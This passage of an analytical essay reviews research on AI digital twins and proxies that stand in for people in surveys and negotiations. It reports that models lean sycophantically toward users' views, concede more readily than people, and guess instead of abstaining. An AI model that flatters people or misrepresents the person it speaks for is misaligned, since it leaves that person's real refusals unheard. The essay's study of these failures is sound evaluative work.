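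Replacing the whole group has a different weakness, which is that errors can cancel. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that a proxy expresses, on average, a mixture of the person's preference $\theta$ and the model's prior $\mu$, its starting assumption about people in general:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta']=\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\mu.$$

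The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are planning a weekend, and the plan is the average of what their proxies express. Alice wants it 80% introverted and Bob 30%. If the prior is 55% and $\lambda$ is one half, Alice's proxy expresses 67.5% and Bob's 42.5%. These average to 55%, the same plan Alice and Bob would have settled on themselves, although each proxy misreports its principal's preference by 12.5 points.

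In this model the average error is $(1-\lambda)(\mu-\theta)$, which is zero for someone who already agrees with the default and largest for the person furthest from it. The model is an assumption, but some evidence points in the same direction. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of twins built from up to 500 of each person's survey answers, in which a few profile variables predicted the twins better than they predicted the people. Such a twin is likely to get an answer like Maria's lone "no" wrong.

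### The reasons behind the verdict

Some procedures require a proxy to do more than match every vote. Suppose three care workers agree that the draft is acceptable only if the assistant detects lapses reliably and the agency treats reported workers fairly.

| | Reliable detection? | Fair agency? | Accept the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria | Yes | No | No |
| A third worker | No | Yes | No |
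| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can reject a draft when its members vote on it directly, but adopt it when they vote on each condition and accept whatever follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the same conflict among judges in a court.

If Maria's proxy rejects the draft for the wrong reason, doubting the detector and trusting the agency, a vote on the draft comes out the same. But in a vote on the conditions, reliable detection now loses two to one, and the group rejects a draft it would have adopted had the proxy given Maria's reasons. So an outcome measure can detect wrong reasons, but only if the procedure uses reasons. Mediated drafting does, because a developer who heard the proxy's objection would improve the detector and leave the agency's disciplinary powers unchanged, even though Maria objected to those powers.

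Current models seem worse at simulating people's reasons than their fluency suggests. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. They coded each explanation as a set of considerations for or against buying, such as price or trust in the product's claims. Knowing the reasons a respondent gave substantially improved predictions of whether she would buy. The reasons that models simulated for her sounded plausible but often echoed the product description. The study is small, comes from a startup and covers one type of product. The women also gave their reasons after their ratings, so some may be rationalizations.

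A proxy's reasons can also indicate whether to trust its verdict. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), digital twins predicted people's ratings and rankings more accurately when their stated reasoning was closer to the person's. Although this is only a correlation, a tester can use it by comparing the proxy's reasoning with the person's before the next draft arrives, when nobody yet knows the person's verdict on it.

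### Change when the person changes

The DeepMind proxies had an easy task in one respect, because each had the person's opinion on the question at issue, written earlier in the same session. Maria's twin works from files that may be a year old, and even a fresh briefing can go out of date during the discussion if another participant says something persuasive.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow that kind of change. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person's second answer. When given the person's real starting view, the models had average errors of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. People kept their original view more often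 than the models predicted, but those who changed it moved further than predicted. When the models had to infer the starting view from demographic and personality data, their predictions failed altogether.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) similarly found that other people's opinions sway models more easily than they sway humans. Over several rounds, a proxy that concedes a little each time could end up accepting a draft the person would still reject. It could also miss the one argument that would have changed the person's mind completely.

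An outcome measure can detect both failures if the tester compares the proxy with the person's current views and if the change affects the result. If the tester uses last year's answers instead, a proxy scores better for failing to change. People's corrections to their proxies can also be hard to interpret. Users of Habermolt can edit the opinions that their agents submit, but Low and colleagues cannot tell whether an edit fixes a mistake or records a change of mind. If Maria rejects in March what her agent said in January, the agent may have been wrong in January or only out of date by March. The developer would need to know what she thought in January to tell which.

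### Knowing when to abstain

Sometimes a proxy doesn't have enough information to determine what the person would say. Maria's half-hour briefing covered reports to the agency and to families, but the latest draft has a clause on storing recordings. The proxy should ask her or say that it cannot answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a helpfully strict definition of abstention, which excludes an agent that silently picks an option or that acts first and mentions its doubts afterwards.

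*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask the user for details they can't infer, using 130 phone errands such as booking a restaurant. The agents had 3,051 past events from a simulated user's phone. They could infer some missing details from these events, such as the usual restaurant, but only the user could supply others, such as how many people were coming tonight. The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, asked for about 44% of the details that only the user knew, and roughly a third of its requests were unnecessary. Adding a separate clarification stage made agents ask for more of the details they needed, but also made them ask more unnecessary questions. The test had only one simulated user, and errands are simpler than agreements, but a user who notices a wrong booking can cancel it, which may not be possible with an agreement.

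On Habermolt, agents acting without their users are supposed to join a deliberation only if they judge their notes on the user sufficient. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents submitted this way opened with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had at least 200 characters of notes. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's default view. If so, many of those agents should not have joined the deliberation.

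An outcome measure is worse than useless for this condition because it rewards guessing. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that Maria would accept the clause on recordings. A proxy that votes yes has a 60% chance of matching her vote, while one that abstains has no chance, because she would have voted. Abstaining may not protect Maria either. If the rule requires unanimity among the votes cast, an abstention lets the clause through just as a "yes" would, so she is protected only if the procedure waits for her answer.

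### Getting refusals right

When refusals are rare, a proxy can miss them all and still have high overall accuracy. If Maria would accept 18 drafts out of 20, a proxy that always accepts is right 90% of the time but misses both of her refusals. Measuring outcomes will reveal these errors only where a refusal affects the outcome, as it does under unanimity.

Groups can also achieve similar total gains while refusing offers at very different rates. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and models then played from the same starting positions. In the medium version of the game, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the possible gains and human groups 59%. But people made fairer-looking offers that others rejected more often, while the models made cautious, conceding offers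 that other models usually accepted. The models were from 2024 and played only against each other. A proxy that bargained this way with people might concede much more than its principal would.

The best evidence on refusals comes from people who were free to leave the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

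The simulated messages were only 0.09 points too far along the scale for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 points too far for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and their simulations in 13.5%. The simulated non-buyers asked about the price where the real ones said they were busy, though they did not agree to purchases that the real ones refused. A mediator would probably read those questions as willingness to consider another draft.

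Chen also tried telling the model that the customer might be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth of its former size, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely narrowed, because the model now made the eventual buyers too reluctant. A tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that the instruction had nearly solved the problem.

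## How well models track a person rather than a type of person

Chen's instruction corrected the model's prediction of the average customer but didn't help it tell buyers from non-buyers. Any proxy can have this problem, because it may be right about people like Maria without capturing anything specific to her. Several large studies have now collected answers from both proxies and the people they stand for, so researchers can measure separately how well a proxy matches a type of person and how well it matches the individual.

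### Two parts of an answer

Suppose that person $i$ answers a survey question, and split the answer in two:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's profile, which is whatever the proxy's makers know about them. The term $f(x_i)$ is the average answer among people with that profile, and $e_i$ is the difference between this person's answer and that average. If care workers with Maria's age, certificate and shifts rate the draft rule 6 out of 10 on average, and Maria rates it 2, her $e$ is −4. The reprimand from her agency might explain most of that difference, but so might a bad night before she filled in the form, since $e$ also includes passing moods and slips.

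Since $f$ is an average, $e$ averages zero within every profile and doesn't correlate with $f$. The variances therefore add up, $\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(e)$, and the profile's share of the total is

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A proxy that always gave the exact average for the profile would correlate with individuals at $\sqrt{R^2}$. No proxy that uses only the profile can do better. The boundary between type and person depends on what the profile includes. If the developer adds the reprimand to Maria's file, the reprimand's effect moves from $e$ into $f$, and the type becomes narrower.

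### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) estimated both parts for 14,000 people, 500 from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. They built one synthetic respondent per person from 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real person had also answered, on topics such as trust, politics, immigration and climate.

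Suchecki and Florès estimated $f$ by fitting a regression to the human answers and applying it only to people left out of the fit. The profile explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, so a perfect profile-based proxy would correlate with individuals' answers at about $\sqrt{0.192}\approx 0.44$.

| | Correlation with the matched person | Correlation with the average for the profile |
|---|---|---|
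| Regression on the profile | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| The real people | – | 0.44 |

The models followed the typical answer for a profile more closely than real people with that profile did, but they matched the particular person poorly.

The two columns are connected. If a proxy's answer $\hat y$ is uncorrelated with $e$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat y,y)=\mathrm{corr}(\hat y,f)\times\sqrt{R^2}.$$

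For Gemini this gives $0.59\times 0.44\approx 0.26$, close to the observed 0.28. For GPT-5-mini it gives 0.24, compared with an observed 0.26. Multiplying separately for each of the 15 questions and then averaging barely changes either figure. The profile therefore seems to account for over nine tenths of the match.

This calculation assumes that the proxy has no information about $e$ and that the regression has found the true average. The first assumption holds almost by design, because the models saw only the 31 facts. The second is only approximately true, because the regression adds up the effects of separate facts and ignores how they combine. The leftover 0.02 probably comes from patterns in the profile that the regression missed. So the experiment could not have shown a model tracking the individual. It did show that both models used the profile much less well than a simple regression,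 although the regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of other people's answers to the same questions.

People's answers are also partly noise. If 70% of the variance in an answer were repeatable, even a perfect model of someone's stable view would correlate with their answer at only $\sqrt{0.7}\approx 0.84$. Suchecki and Florès could not measure this share for their respondents, but if it were 70%, the gap between 0.44 and 0.84 would reflect stable individual views that the profile does not capture.

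### More typical than real people

The next table splits the variance of each set of answers, on a scale where the total for real people is 1.

| | Predicted by the profile | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The profile accounted for two to three times as much variation among the synthetic respondents as among the people they were based on, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The models tended to rely on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When asked whether they felt personally responsible for reducing climate change, the rating for "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of what the profile predicted in GPT-5-mini's answers. For real people it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more. A persona of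 Maria that scores high on following rules might accept a reporting rule for that reason alone, while Maria, who also follows rules, objects because of how her agency treats the workers it hears about.

The synthetic answers were also too closely tied to one another. Suchecki and Florès measured this by the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations among the 15 questions. It equals 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. Real people scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. This matters when a group negotiates a package. If 60% of care workers accept the clause on reports and 60% accept the clause on recordings, the share who accept both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Proxies whose opinions hang together too neatly can get both clauses right and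 the package wrong.

Running a persona repeatedly does not recover what is particular to the individual. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, its answers varied between runs by 0.098 on the scale above, or 12% of the human remainder of 0.808. A developer who runs Maria's persona a hundred times gets guesses that disagree far less than a hundred workers like her would.

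Suchecki and Florès then hid the three facts that mattered most for each question. This cut the variation explained by the profile by about half. The remaining facts made up for only 14–19% of the loss, and the most common answer rose from 45% of responses to 55%. They conclude that the models do not represent their own ignorance. That is a little unfair, because the prompt required exactly one of the listed answers, so the models had no way to express doubt. But many deployed proxies will have to answer similar forms.

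Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and all the prompts were in English and told the model to role-play "a consumer". Some of the exact figures may depend on these choices.

### Twins with hundreds of answers

Richer data could in principle let a profile capture much more of the person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500* for this purpose, a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They put the same questions to each person's digital twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers.

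| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to 14 demographic facts did not improve accuracy by a statistically detectable amount. It did improve the correlation, so the twins were not simply demographic personas. But a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variance, and the twins' answers were on average closer to a demographic persona's (a distance of 0.132) than to the actual person's (0.252).

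Some of the twins' errors bear on Maria's case. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their humans' answers were, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. A care worker's twin whose answers were too accepting of a machine reporting on her would fit this pattern, although none of the 19 studies concerned surveillance at work.

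Better-chosen data may also be more useful than more data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied how much information their models received about each person before predicting answers to a personality test. A subset of highly relevant information worked nearly as well as all of it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full transcript of survey answers with a learned summary of which answers matter for which kinds of question. With the summary, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, predicted 62% of answers exactly, up from 57%. So some of the shortfall comes from models failing to find the relevant evidence in a long file. A twin built from five years of Maria's notes might likewise miss the reprimand among thousands of routine visits.

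### Why accuracy looks better than correlation

Zhang and Ma also tested several models on 17 tasks from the Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

Both results can hold because a proxy can score high on accuracy by giving the answers that nearly everyone gives. If most people answer 6 on a seven-point scale, a proxy that always answers 6 is highly accurate, but its answers don't correlate with those of individuals. Two proxies can also be equally accurate but differ in correlation. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right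 order.

Correlations can also overstate how well a proxy tracks a person if researchers calculate them across questions for one person. Such a correlation is high when the proxy correctly predicts which statements people in general agree with. Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations of this kind. For an agreement, the correlation across people is usually more informative, because the developer needs to know which workers object.

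People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a proxy's accuracy by people's own consistency on a retest, which raises the figures further. This is reasonable, since no one should expect a proxy to predict Maria's answers better than her own earlier answers do. The adjustment raised the accuracy of Toubia and colleagues' twins from 72% to 88%, and the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study (2024) reported an adjusted accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* introduced that result to a wide audience.

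The division does not remove the credit a proxy gets for giving common answers, as the November 2026 revision of the interview study shows. The revision used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and excluded questions that overlapped substantively with the interview. The last column below uses a different scale, on which a proxy scores 0% if it gives everyone the most common answer and 100% if it matches people's answers as consistently as they repeat their own.

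| Method | Exact matches | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A proxy with no information about any individual scores 75% on the normalized measure. An advertised score in the high eighties can therefore mean that a proxy is about halfway between predicting how people in general would answer and predicting how a particular person would.

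### The best results, and where they stop

Covering half or two thirds of that distance is still an achievement, and a much better result than a correlation of 0.2 suggests. Park and colleagues also estimated the correlation between the attitudes behind people's coarse answers and those behind their proxies' answers. With interviews and surveys combined, it was 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, or 0.74 after correcting for noise on both sides. This method generally gives higher figures than an ordinary correlation, so the comparison with Peng and colleagues is not exact, but the difference in method cannot easily explain a gap this large.

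The kind of question probably matters more than how new the model is. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation under any setting was 0.232. They mostly asked about new situations, whereas the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family. People hold settled views on these topics, and those views connect with much else they say in a two-hour interview. The interview study had a similar contrast, as rich data did not help predict choices in five economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

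Maria's vote on the care assistant would depend partly on her views of her employer, which are probably as settled as many people's views on politics, and a good interview might bring them out. But she has never worked beside this assistant, and the rule would affect her job. There is little reason to assume that her twin would predict her vote on the draft as well as her answers to a survey about family life.

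The best result in the interview study came from fine-tuning an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. The model reached 75.2% exact matches with rich data but only 62.2% with demographics, which is good evidence that the personal information accounted for the improvement. To use this method, though, the developer would have to ask many care workers about the actual draft, and could just as easily ask Maria directly.

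The models in the Brazilian policy experiment were also trained on other people's choices. In work first published in 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo compared six fine-tuned models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing voters the right-wing candidate's. The models tended to predict individual choices more accurately than the rule. This supports the idea that voters want to mix policies from different parties, but it is weaker evidence that the models track individuals, since a model can beat the rule by learning that some policies are popular with everyone.

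Newer methods have had less encouraging results with personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people, given either text those people had written or their actual trait scores. Average errors were often low, but in many set-ups the models' answers stayed close to those they would have given for people in general. A simple way to detect this is to check the results separately for people with unusually high or low scores, as the study did.

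### Estimating what a group thinks

The failure to track individuals would not matter much if the errors cancelled out in a group, and some do. Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents suitable for testing question wording, exploring ideas and comparing broad segments of a population, because these depend mainly on $f$.

Errors that most proxies share do not cancel out when their answers are averaged. In one study, both models made people too interested in politics. About 20% of the real respondents said they were "not at all interested", against 0.1% of the synthetic ones. A simulated consultation would therefore leave out almost all of the uninterested people, who are also the least likely to attend a real one. In the megastudy by Peng and colleagues, the average answer of the digital twins typically differed from the average of their human counterparts by 0.35 standard deviations.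 They calculate that this is about as inaccurate as a survey of ten people, and adding more twins does not reduce the error.

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, also reported poor results for the Pew Research Center. Synthetic surveys built on digital twins estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another chapter of the same study, reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

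CIP's evaluation framework tests how well models predict the answers of groups. The model is given a group's profile and some of its past answers, for example that 70% of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. It then predicts the distribution of the group's answers to a new question, such as one about bonds with AI chatbots. Scoring the whole distribution is a better test than asking for the majority view, because it penalizes a model that erases disagreement within the group. But a high score would not bring an agent closer to passing the "Volitional Turing Test" that CIP proposes for individuals. If half of a group accepts a rule, a model that guesses each member's view by coin toss gets the distribution about right but is wrong about half the members on average.

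A model can match the distribution of answers to each question and still misrepresent how opinions fit together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with fine-tuning for ten demographic groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning came closer to the groups' answers on single questions, while persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which answers go together across groups. Neither method reproduced those patterns well, though both used small models.

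The safest use for groups is to combine twins with real answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines designs in which some people answer and twins supply predictions for others, with the real answers used to correct the twins' errors. A standard result in statistics gives the possible gain. If researchers can generate unlimited predictions and weight them ideally, $n$ real answers are worth

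$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

without twins, where $r$ is the correlation between twins and people. At $r=0.2$, 100 real care workers with twins are worth about 104 without. At $r=0.6$ they would be worth 156. Gudiño-Rosero found a benefit of this kind in Brazil, where a random sample of voters supplemented by model predictions gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences than the sample alone.

### Deciding for one person

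The same correlations are more worrying for a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose 80% of night-shift care workers would accept the draft, and 80% of their twins would too. If $r$ is the correlation between a worker's answer and her twin's, a worker whose twin accepts has a $0.8+0.2r$ chance of accepting. The share of refusals that the twins correctly predict is $0.2+0.8r$.

| Correlation | Chance that she accepts if her twin does | Refusals that the twins catch |
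|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% |

At the megastudy's correlation, a yes from Maria's twin adds almost nothing to the 80% the developer already knew, and the twins miss nearly two thirds of the workers who would refuse. At a correlation of 0.5, nearer to the best interview results, they still miss four in ten. Actual proxies may do worse if they also lean towards acceptance. In one vaccination scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse, but the refusal rates they list for five models range from 0.2% to 9.4%.

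A no from the twin is more useful. At a correlation of 0.2, it raises the chance that Maria would refuse from 20% to 36%, which is a good reason to ask her before the consultation continues.

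## How stable a simulated standpoint is

These odds hold only if Maria's twin answers consistently. If the developer asked it again tomorrow, or described the clauses in different words, it might answer differently even though nothing about Maria had changed. The answer can vary because of randomness in the model's word choice, the wording of the prompt, sycophancy (leaning towards what the questioner seems to want), or drift over a long discussion. A developer who tests for one of these can easily miss the others.

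### How consistent people are

Maria might not give the same answer twice either. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave different answers to the same policy questions when interviewers returned two years later, with little sign that they had reconsidered. He concluded that many had no real opinion on those issues and answered almost at random. Christopher Achen later blamed part of the instability on vague questions. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. Maria may well favour immediate reports if someone asks her about the draft just after she has found a client who missed two days of insulin, but she may not if they ask after another dispute with the agency.

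*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated people with 622 Americans who had rated 14 statements on topics such as taxes and climate. Most of the Americans answered again ten days later, and in 8.1% of cases their second answer fell on the other side of the scale's midpoint. Some of these shifts will have been real changes of mind, so noise probably accounts for less than 8.1%.

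With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the personas that Bang and colleagues used as baselines crossed the midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice as often as people did. With Gemma 4, another open model, all but one kind of persona crossed it less often than people did. A good proxy should presumably waver about as much as the person it represents, so a developer can err by making it waver too much or too little.

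### Asking the same question again

A language model doesn't store a verdict on the draft. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is by turning each probability $p_i$ into

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the model gives Maria's twin a 60% chance of accepting the draft. At $\tau=1$, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. At $\tau=0.15$, that chance rises to 94%, and two runs will disagree 12% of the time.

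A developer can easily exploit this randomness by rerunning the twin until it accepts. If the twin has a 40% chance of accepting on each run, it will accept at least once in five independent runs with probability $1-0.6^5\approx 92\%$.

A simulated person's answers can change between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely word and should therefore give identical output. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked simulated Koreans the same policy questions again at temperature zero, with no discussion in between. On their main model, GPT-6 Sol, 16% of the answers changed, and across six models the figure ranged from 5% to 30%. A likely cause is that small numerical differences between runs on a provider's servers can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

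Bang and colleagues measure consistency by the reliability of an answer,

$$R=\frac{\text{variance between simulated people}}{\text{variance between them}+\text{variance within each one}}.$$

On Qwen, the baseline personas reached only 33% to 59% of the human figure. This is partly because researchers often try to correct for simulated people being too alike by raising the temperature or adding an instruction to be less stereotypical. Both changes mostly make each simulated person's answers more random, whereas real people differ from one another but mostly repeat their own answers.

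Sampling noise is nevertheless the easiest kind of instability to remove. The average of $k$ independent runs has a reliability of

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},$$

so ten runs raise a reliability of 0.3 to 0.81. Averaging does not help with the other three sources, because a slanted prompt or an eager questioner pushes every run the same way.

### Asking in different words

Two prompts can mean the same thing to a person but use different words, and each may resemble different texts from a model's training. The model therefore computes a new set of next-word probabilities for each prompt.

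Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested how prompt wording affects simulations of two classic psychology experiments, one on how an arbitrary number influences estimates and one on how students misjudge their peers' attitudes to drinking. They wrote three versions of a prompt that gave the same information but introduced the role, listed the participant's demographics and phrased the instructions differently. They then scored how likely the simulated and human results were to support the same conclusion. Scores for the best and worst wordings differed by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and experiment. Changing how much the prompt said about the participant made a larger difference, of 3.2 to 24.4 points. The test covered only two models. It also scored results across hundreds of simulated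 participants, so many participants' answers could have changed without affecting the score.

A second study seems more reassuring. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, using three equivalent prompts and running each combination 50 times. Wording explained less than 1% of the variance in scores, but partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, so the assigned level explained around 90%. The moderate persona's self-reported score averaged 15.1 out of 36 when the prompt gave its traits as ratings and 21.1 when it described them in prose. A mixed standpoint like Maria's, which accepts some reports and rejects others, is more like the moderate persona than the extreme ones.

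Political answers can also depend on details that look irrelevant. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in 14 small open models, rephrasing a persona description without changing its meaning could alter the persona's predicted vote in a German election. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 200,000 persona descriptions and found that their themes were linked to consistent shifts in political position, even when the description had no political label. If Maria's file mentions her church choir, the twin may infer a view on workplace surveillance from it.

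The format of the question can matter even more. Jang and colleagues usually offered their personas two statements to choose between. They also tried the original survey questions, which list up to nine options and ask for a first and second choice. They scored those answers as the survey organizations had. The table shows, for GPT-6 Sol, the percentage favouring the first of two policies.

| Policies | Real survey | Two statements | Original list | Shuffled list |
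|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 94 | 95 |
| Adapting to floods and heat over switching energy sources | 70 | 97 | 50 | 42 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 71 | 76 |

Shuffling the options changed these results by at most eight points, but switching from two statements to the original list raised the personas' support for renewable technology from 12% to 94%. The two formats aren't paraphrases of each other, and people's answers would also differ somewhat between them. Across the seven comparable questions, though, the average gap from the real survey hardly changed (29 points with two statements, 31 with the original list), so a developer who looked only at that average would have thought the personas were stable.

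### Leaning towards the questioner

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between replies, and people may choose the replies that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weak preference for agreement, often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Telling a model about the person it was talking to had a larger effect.

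To measure this, they generated 3,298 messages from one fictional user, each meant to draw agreement, and labelled whether each message's claim deserved it. Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions. In some, the model first saw a one-paragraph profile of the user, a profile of somebody else, or a long earlier conversation. An automated grader, which agreed with human judges on about 92% of test items, counted the replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have.

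A matching profile placed just before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. Even without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the writers seemed open to it.

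Smaller tests mostly had similar results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to 16–45% more sycophantic agreement in three models but found no significant change in GPT-5.1. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that even basic demographic information made models more open to a user's opinion in a debate.

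All these models were assistants answering a user. Maria's twin has her profile in its prompt but answers the developer. It may lean towards Maria and exaggerate the views in her file, or lean towards the developer and accept the draft because the question implies that a lot of work went into it and that everyone else has agreed.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) is closer to this case because its models spoke as assigned characters. Most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one, perhaps because a described character gives the model something to stay consistent with. But in 9 of 13 models, the more agreeable the character, the more sycophantic the answers. The description of a person may therefore itself make a proxy sycophantic. If Maria's appraisals call her warm and cooperative, as appraisals of care workers often do, a model may treat those words as a reason for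 her to say yes.

### Drifting during a discussion

In a discussion, each new remark becomes part of the prompt. The description of Maria stays at the top but makes up a shrinking share of the text, while the twin's earlier remarks become evidence of what the character thinks. A concession in the first round can therefore make another more likely in the second.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also had their personas talk for 18 turns with a partner instructed to ask simple questions and offer no opinions. The personas' descriptions of themselves barely changed. But other models, reading the conversation without knowing the assigned level, rated the high-ADHD persona's symptoms at 17.5 out of 36 after six turns and 14.0 after 18. Some of this fall may not be drift, because the topic may have changed or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Still, the difference between the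 self-descriptions and the ratings suggests that asking a proxy whether it still holds its view is a poor test.

The megastudy by Peng and colleagues gives another reason to distrust self-reports. When asked what mattered in deciding whether to share a news article, the twins rated the number of likes least important. But when they rated actual articles, likes had far more influence on the twins than on the people they were based on.

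### Changing position without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues studied whether simulated citizens change their positions because of what others say. They used 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and eight questions from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate.

Even before any discussion, the personas' opinions differed from the real survey by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When two demographic groups disagreed in the survey, no model reproduced the direction of the difference in more than half of the 110 comparisons. Giving GPT-6 Sol four demographic facts about a persona reduced the gap from 41 points to 30, and adding a full life story left it at 31.

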